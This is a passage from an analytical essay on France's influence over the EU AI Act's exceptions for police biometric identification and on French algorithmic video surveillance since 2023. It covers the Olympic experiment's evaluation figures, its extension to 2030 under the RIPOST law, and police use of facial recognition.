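Members of the French parliament had made a more detailed case for police use than the government did, and they attached more conditions. Daubresse, de Belenet and Durain (2022), in *La reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public*, a report for the Senate's law committee, proposed a law that would allow experiments for three years, with public evaluations by independent scientists and ethics specialists. Parliament would then have to decide again whether France needed the technology. The senators thought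 that even software that uses no biometric data needed an explicit legal basis. They considered this urgent because the 2024 Olympic Games would require software to detect abandoned packages and suspicious crowd movements. (None of the French statements that Maggiore and colleagues quote mentions the Games.)

The senators would have allowed live identification in three situations. Investigators could use it to follow someone who had just committed a serious offence, or to search a limited area for serious offenders and missing people. The authorities could use it to protect major events and sensitive sites against a terrorist threat. Intelligence services could use it against imminent threats to national security. Depending on the case, a magistrate, a prefect or the commission that oversees intelligence techniques would give permission. A prefect represents the government locally, and so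 would hardly count as the independent authority that the Act requires.

In other respects the report was stricter than the Act. The senators wanted to ban emotion analysis except for health and research, and to ban live biometric surveillance at demonstrations and near places of worship. They also wanted to ban sorting people by ethnic origin, sex or sexual orientation, although their list omitted religion and political opinion, the two traits in the government's later letter.

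In the National Assembly, the European affairs committee debated the Act on 15 November 2023, the same day as the French warning about companies. In *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, Le Grip (2023), the rapporteur and a member of President Macron's party, wanted to let the security services use AI, including live facial recognition, under the control of judges. She also feared that heavy rules would put European companies behind their rivals. She supported supervised experiments with temporary exemptions from the rules, and said the French executive was very attached to such experiments. Manuel Bompard, from the same party as Bernalicis, moved to delete the paragraph endorsing police use. He argued that such use led towards generalised surveillance and was far from effective. The committee rejected his amendment and sent its opinion to the Commission and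 the European Parliament.

Le Grip's position overlaps with the government's, but she expressly supported an exclusion only for military and national defence purposes. She said the institutions still disagreed on national security.

### How much France decided

The Council adopts laws like the AI Act by qualified majority, and a blocking minority needs at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France has about 15 per cent, so it could not have stopped the Act alone. Together with the eight states that supported it on national security, it represented more than 40 per cent, which was enough to block the Act. Ministers adopted the Council's opening position unanimously in December 2022.

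Other governments pressed for police powers too. Spain's ambassador defended predictive policing in October 2023, and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban on it a month later. Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia opposed extending bans to law enforcement. Campaigners in Germany made a similar criticism of their own government. When the Council agreed its position, AlgorithmWatch's *The Council's General Approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* (2022) announced an analysis of how the German government had "decided not to protect people against the risks of AI".

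Spain probably had more influence over the wording than any other state in the last months, because it wrote the drafts. Its October note already contained the exemption that lets police identify a first suspect from recordings without authorisation. According to Table.Media's *AI Act*, Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who negotiated for Parliament, said the final text no longer matched the December deal on crucial points and blamed the Spanish presidency.

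Parliament was also divided. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues*, its negotiator Dragoș Tudorache had told Euronews that "we want a hard ban" on facial recognition in public places. Henning writes that during the December talks, Tudorache and the leader of the Social Democrats, whose party governed Spain, seem to have supported the Council's demands for a time. Brando Benifei, the lead Social Democrat negotiator, opposed those demands.

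Parliament kept some limits. The Council had wanted police only to notify the authorities when they deployed retrospective identification, but the Act requires authorisation for targeted searches. The Council had also proposed allowing 48 hours to request authorisation after an emergency use of live identification, and the Act allows 24.

LQDN is therefore right that France worked to weaken the bans, and Barrot largely concedes this for national security. "Historic responsibility" is harder to defend if it means the Act would have been much stricter without France. Maggiore and colleagues quote only a few sentences from a large set of documents and do not compare how often or how forcefully the 27 states intervened. Their evidence shows what France asked for, but not that the other governments would have accepted Parliament's bans if France had not opposed them. The Slovenian and Spanish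 drafts suggest that they would not have.

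## What has happened in France since

France legalised some algorithmic video surveillance (VSA) before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed police and transport operators to run the software on surveillance cameras and drones, as an experiment, until 31 March 2025. The AI Act therefore wasn't what first made VSA legal in France, but it could still have helped the government keep, extend or defend it.

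### The Olympic experiment

Under the 2023 law, the software could only be used to help protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, according to a Sénat review of the experiment. The law did not allow facial recognition. A government decree listed the situations the software could be used to detect, and operators tested eight: people or vehicles in a closed area, movement in the wrong direction, dense crowds, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, firearms, fires, and people on the ground after a fall. The software sent an alert to an agent, who looked at the image and decided what to do. The Constitutional Council upheld the scheme on 17 May 2023, with one reservation about how to interpret it.

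The practical case for the software is that the national railway company SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

The law also required an evaluation by a committee that included members of parliament. The committee (Comité d'évaluation) published its findings in January 2025 as *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*. The four operators that took part were the Paris police, SNCF, the RATP and the city of Cannes. The results varied a great deal by task.

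| What the software looked for | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a closed area | RATP, Olympic Games | 1,546 | 324 |
| People in a closed area | SNCF, 56 days | 893 | 233 |
| Dense crowds | RATP, Olympic Games | 346 | 41 |
| Dense crowds | Paris police, Paralympic Games | 401 | 42 |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympic Games | 21 | 0 |
| Sudden crowd movements | Paris police, Paralympic Games | 2 | 0 |
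| Fires | Paris police, Paralympic Games | 7 | 3 |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympic Games | 193 | 151 |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, 56 days | 629 | 423 |

Even correct alerts were rarely useful. The RATP received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, of which 1,569 were correct but only 14 had operational value. For example, software that detects people in metro tunnels also detects the RATP's own staff. The Paris police did better during the Paralympics, when the command room acted on 55 of their 431 alerts.

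Detecting abandoned objects was a particular problem. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 abandoned-object alerts, of which 168 were wrong, 81 concerned cleaning equipment, and 21 were relevant. The software also sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for objects.

At the Cannes film festival the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them and never needed to send anyone out. The firearm detector reacted to people scratching their noses and missed some of the guns police were carrying. It improved in later tests, and at the Christmas market it spotted soldiers' weapons and a toy gun won at the fair. Fire and fall detection performed very poorly, and in one case the software mistook the pavement for a person lying on the ground.

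The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the software had "limited but real" operational value and that the experiment, as designed and run, had not infringed civil liberties. It left politicians to decide whether to continue. The numbers are not enough to decide this, partly because the Games were an unusual test. Alerts were less useful with so many police officers already on the ground, and some operators had set high alert thresholds to avoid overloading staff.

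### From 2025 to 2030

Parliament tried to extend the experiment to the end of 2027 through an amendment to a law on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no link to the original bill. The objection was procedural, so the government remained free to try again.

The government put the same extension into its bill on the 2030 Winter Games in France. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills and is also the highest administrative court, did not object. It said in May 2025 that more time would let France decide at the end of the period whether to abandon VSA or make it permanent. In the Assemblée nationale, a deputy told the committee examining the bill that there had been too little time to prepare VSA before the 2024 Games. Parliament adopted the bill on 5 February 2026, with a new evaluation due by 30 September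 2027.

The old authorisation had expired more than ten months earlier. The AI Act was in force during that gap, but it did not authorise French operators to continue the experiment.

The government proposed a further extension without waiting for the second evaluation. It did so in the RIPOST bill, a broad public order bill that also dealt with illegal raves, dangerous driving and drug use. CNIL had given its opinion on the extension by 12 March 2026, five weeks after the vote.

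According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), Article 50 of the resulting law extends the experiment until 2030 and no longer limits it to events. Authorities can now also use VSA around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether that exposure is permanent or due to exceptional circumstances. They can authorise it for up to three months at a time and renew it as long as the threat lasts. The interior minister decides which buildings and places qualify, and had not published the list by September 2026.

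LQDN expects this to make VSA close to permanent and possible in any French town. Its fear about the wording has some basis, since the authorities had already judged Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches risky enough to qualify. The Conseil d'État was less worried, arguing that the criteria still required particularly serious risks and that a longer and wider experiment would produce a better evaluation. But it agreed with CNIL that the minister could not just list a general category of places. If a place is not permanently at risk, the minister has to justify adding it individually. The Conseil also acknowledged that the eligible places would include some where people worship or demonstrate.

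The law committee of the Assemblée nationale adopted *Amendement n°CL318*, by Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, and deleted the bill's VSA article because the evaluations had shown the software to be ineffective. The right-wing UDR group then proposed restoring the article, calling VSA "operationally useful", in a version that would have let an authorisation last as long as the permit for the cameras themselves. Another amendment limited authorisations for places exposed by exceptional circumstances to three months, renewable, and required the authorities to suspend VSA as soon as the conditions no longer held. Opponents also tabled an amendment to prevent the software's use at political and trade union demonstrations.

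Parliament adopted the law in July 2026. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August. Article 50 remained in the law.

This history fits LQDN's description of a "strategy of small steps" fairly well. An experiment for one summer's Games has become a scheme that will run for at least seven years, and the government widened it before learning the results of its first renewal. In May 2026, *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (Verzelen, Médevielle and colleagues, 2026) went further and proposed making VSA generally available. But all these steps were in French law, so they support LQDN's account of how exceptions grow more than its account of the AI Act.

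### How the AI Act came into the debate

There is little sign that VSA's French supporters cited the Act, as one would expect them to if it had given VSA new legitimacy. In its opinion on the RIPOST bill, the Conseil d'État found that the VSA provisions conflicted with neither the constitution nor France's international commitments, and did not mention the AI Act in that part of its analysis. The dispute between the Socialists and the UDR was about whether the software worked.

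The Assemblée nationale passed a bill to let shops use VSA against theft until the end of 2027 and sent it to the Sénat. Supporters relied on a French precedent, the 2023 Olympic law, although the new use had nothing to do with terrorism or crowds. In his report for the Assemblée, the rapporteur explained that he had rewritten the text to include that law's safeguards. He presented the bill as a continuation of what France had done for the Games of 2024 and 2030.

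The main exception is the evaluation committee, which examined whether the Olympic software complied with the AI Act and concluded that it seemed to. The committee thought the software might fall under the law enforcement heading of Annex III, which covers tools that assess the risk of someone committing a crime or becoming a victim of one. It then applied the Article 6(3) exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. In its view, software without facial recognition was not high-risk because it merely improved the result of an already completed human activity.

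This is close to what LQDN had warned about. An official committee used the filter to exempt software that analyses people in public places from the Act's main duties. Its reasoning was also weak, because the software sends its alert before the agent has examined the scene, so there is no completed human activity to improve. The committee may still have reached the right result, since software that counts a crowd or detects a bag probably doesn't match any entry in Annex III. It added that French law already imposed most of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, including human supervision. The finding therefore made little practical difference, and the committee did not use it to argue for an extension.

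In a note on the transport security bill, La Quadrature du Net (2024) warned that a new VSA experiment would directly contradict EU law and expose France to sanctions from the Court of Justice. In its September 2026 review of Article 50 of the RIPOST law, LQDN blamed companies and French politicians for the spread of VSA and did not mention the AI Act.

LQDN could use the silence to make a good argument that the Act failed to stop VSA. If the EU had banned VSA, as LQDN wanted, the French parliament could hardly have extended it twice in 2026, and the government's legal advisers could not have ignored the Act. The stronger claim that the Act made VSA more acceptable in France would require evidence that somebody relied on the Act.

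### VSA that remained illegal

French authorities also continued to treat some VSA as unlawful after the EU adopted the Act. According to the Conseil d'État, CNIL inspected the city of Nice in April 2023 and found software that detected people or vehicles crossing a line or entering a zone. In November 2024 it gave the city formal notice, under France's 1978 data protection act, to hand over an impact assessment and request CNIL's opinion. In January 2025, in a case brought by LQDN, the administrative court in Grenoble ruled that the town of Moirans was unlawfully using BriefCam, a program that searches recorded footage.

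According to La Quadrature du Net, both CNIL and the Conseil d'État have found that software which analyses customers' movements in shops to detect theft is illegal. The Conseil d'État decision it cites dates from June 2024, a month after the Council adopted the Act. Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, tried to legalise such software through the RIPOST bill, but the joint committee of the two houses removed his amendment.

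These cases confirm EDRi's argument that the Act would not override the older rules, but they are less reassuring about enforcement. CNIL issued a formal notice nineteen months after its inspection in Nice, and LQDN reports that shops are still installing the software on a large scale. The shop bill would also temporarily remove the legal obstacle, which illustrates LQDN's complaint that companies deploy a product first and then ask parliament to legalise it.

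### Searching the police files by face

French police can use facial recognition to compare a face in a photograph or video with the pictures in the TAJ, their criminal records database. The TAJ can include people who were questioned but never prosecuted. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) cites a finding by the investigative outlet Disclose that police used the technology up to one million times in 2024, or up to about 2,700 times a day.

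LQDN calls the legal basis "very contestable". It consists mainly of a provision in the code of criminal procedure, introduced by government decree, that allows the TAJ to hold photographs suitable for facial recognition. The Conseil d'État rejected LQDN's challenge to the provision in April 2022, so the police can cite a court decision in their favour. But that decision concerned the existence of the tool, and EU data protection law requires each use to be strictly necessary. A million uses in a year doesn't prove that officers ignore this test, but it makes it hard to believe that they treat facial recognition as a last resort.

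The AI Act did not create this practice, which LQDN was already criticising in 2021. The Act also does little to restrict it yet, because the rules on retrospective identification in Article 26(10) will not apply to police until December 2027.

After violence and looting around the demonstrations of 17 October 2026, the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, defended a series of measures before a parliamentary committee, including longer police custody for some suspects, according to LCP's *Les violences du 17 octobre s'invitent dans une audition de Gérald Darmanin* (2026). He also announced that facial recognition would help identify people taking part in the protest movement, La Quadrature du Net reported on 2 November. Police can search footage from street cameras, shop cameras and drones, as well as the thousands of videos that protesters posted.

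What the Act would allow depends on whether the minister meant looters or everyone who marched. Under Article 26(10), police could still identify a looter in a video, probably without authorisation, but could not lawfully search for every face in a peaceful crowd. The Act would therefore add a limit that protects ordinary protesters, but it would be weak in practice because police initially decide who counts as a suspect.

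Officers also use facial recognition in the street. In La Brèche's *Les forces de l'ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026), the Disclose journalist Ariane Lavrilleux discusses her investigation into the tool, which is available on the work phones of all police officers and gendarmes. The investigation opens with Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook whom police stopped in Marseille in April 2025. They photographed him with their phones. He did not have to show papers, and he said they left him alone once they saw he was in France legally.

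A check of this kind looks much like live identification, since the match is immediate and happens in a public place. But it is doubtful that the ban in Article 5 covers it. The ban concerns identification at a distance, and the Act's preamble preserves the power of police to use databases when a person they have stopped refuses to give their identity or can't prove it. Ahmed's account doesn't fit that description easily, because the police photographed him instead of asking for his papers. Even so, data protection law and French law on identity checks probably provide better grounds for objecting to what happened to him. Lavrilleux, too, considers the use of the tool illegal.

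### No law on live identification

France does not appear to have passed the law that police would need before using live facial recognition under the Act's exceptions. The Olympic law and its extensions cannot fill that role, because the rules on French surveillance cameras exclude facial recognition. The Conseil d'État stressed this exclusion when it approved the RIPOST provisions. It also asked the government to write the same exclusion into the rules on number-plate readers, which can photograph the people inside a car.

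The Act's list of exceptions, the part LQDN attacked most strongly, had not given French police any new power by late 2026. That could change, because Darmanin wants to legalise live identification.
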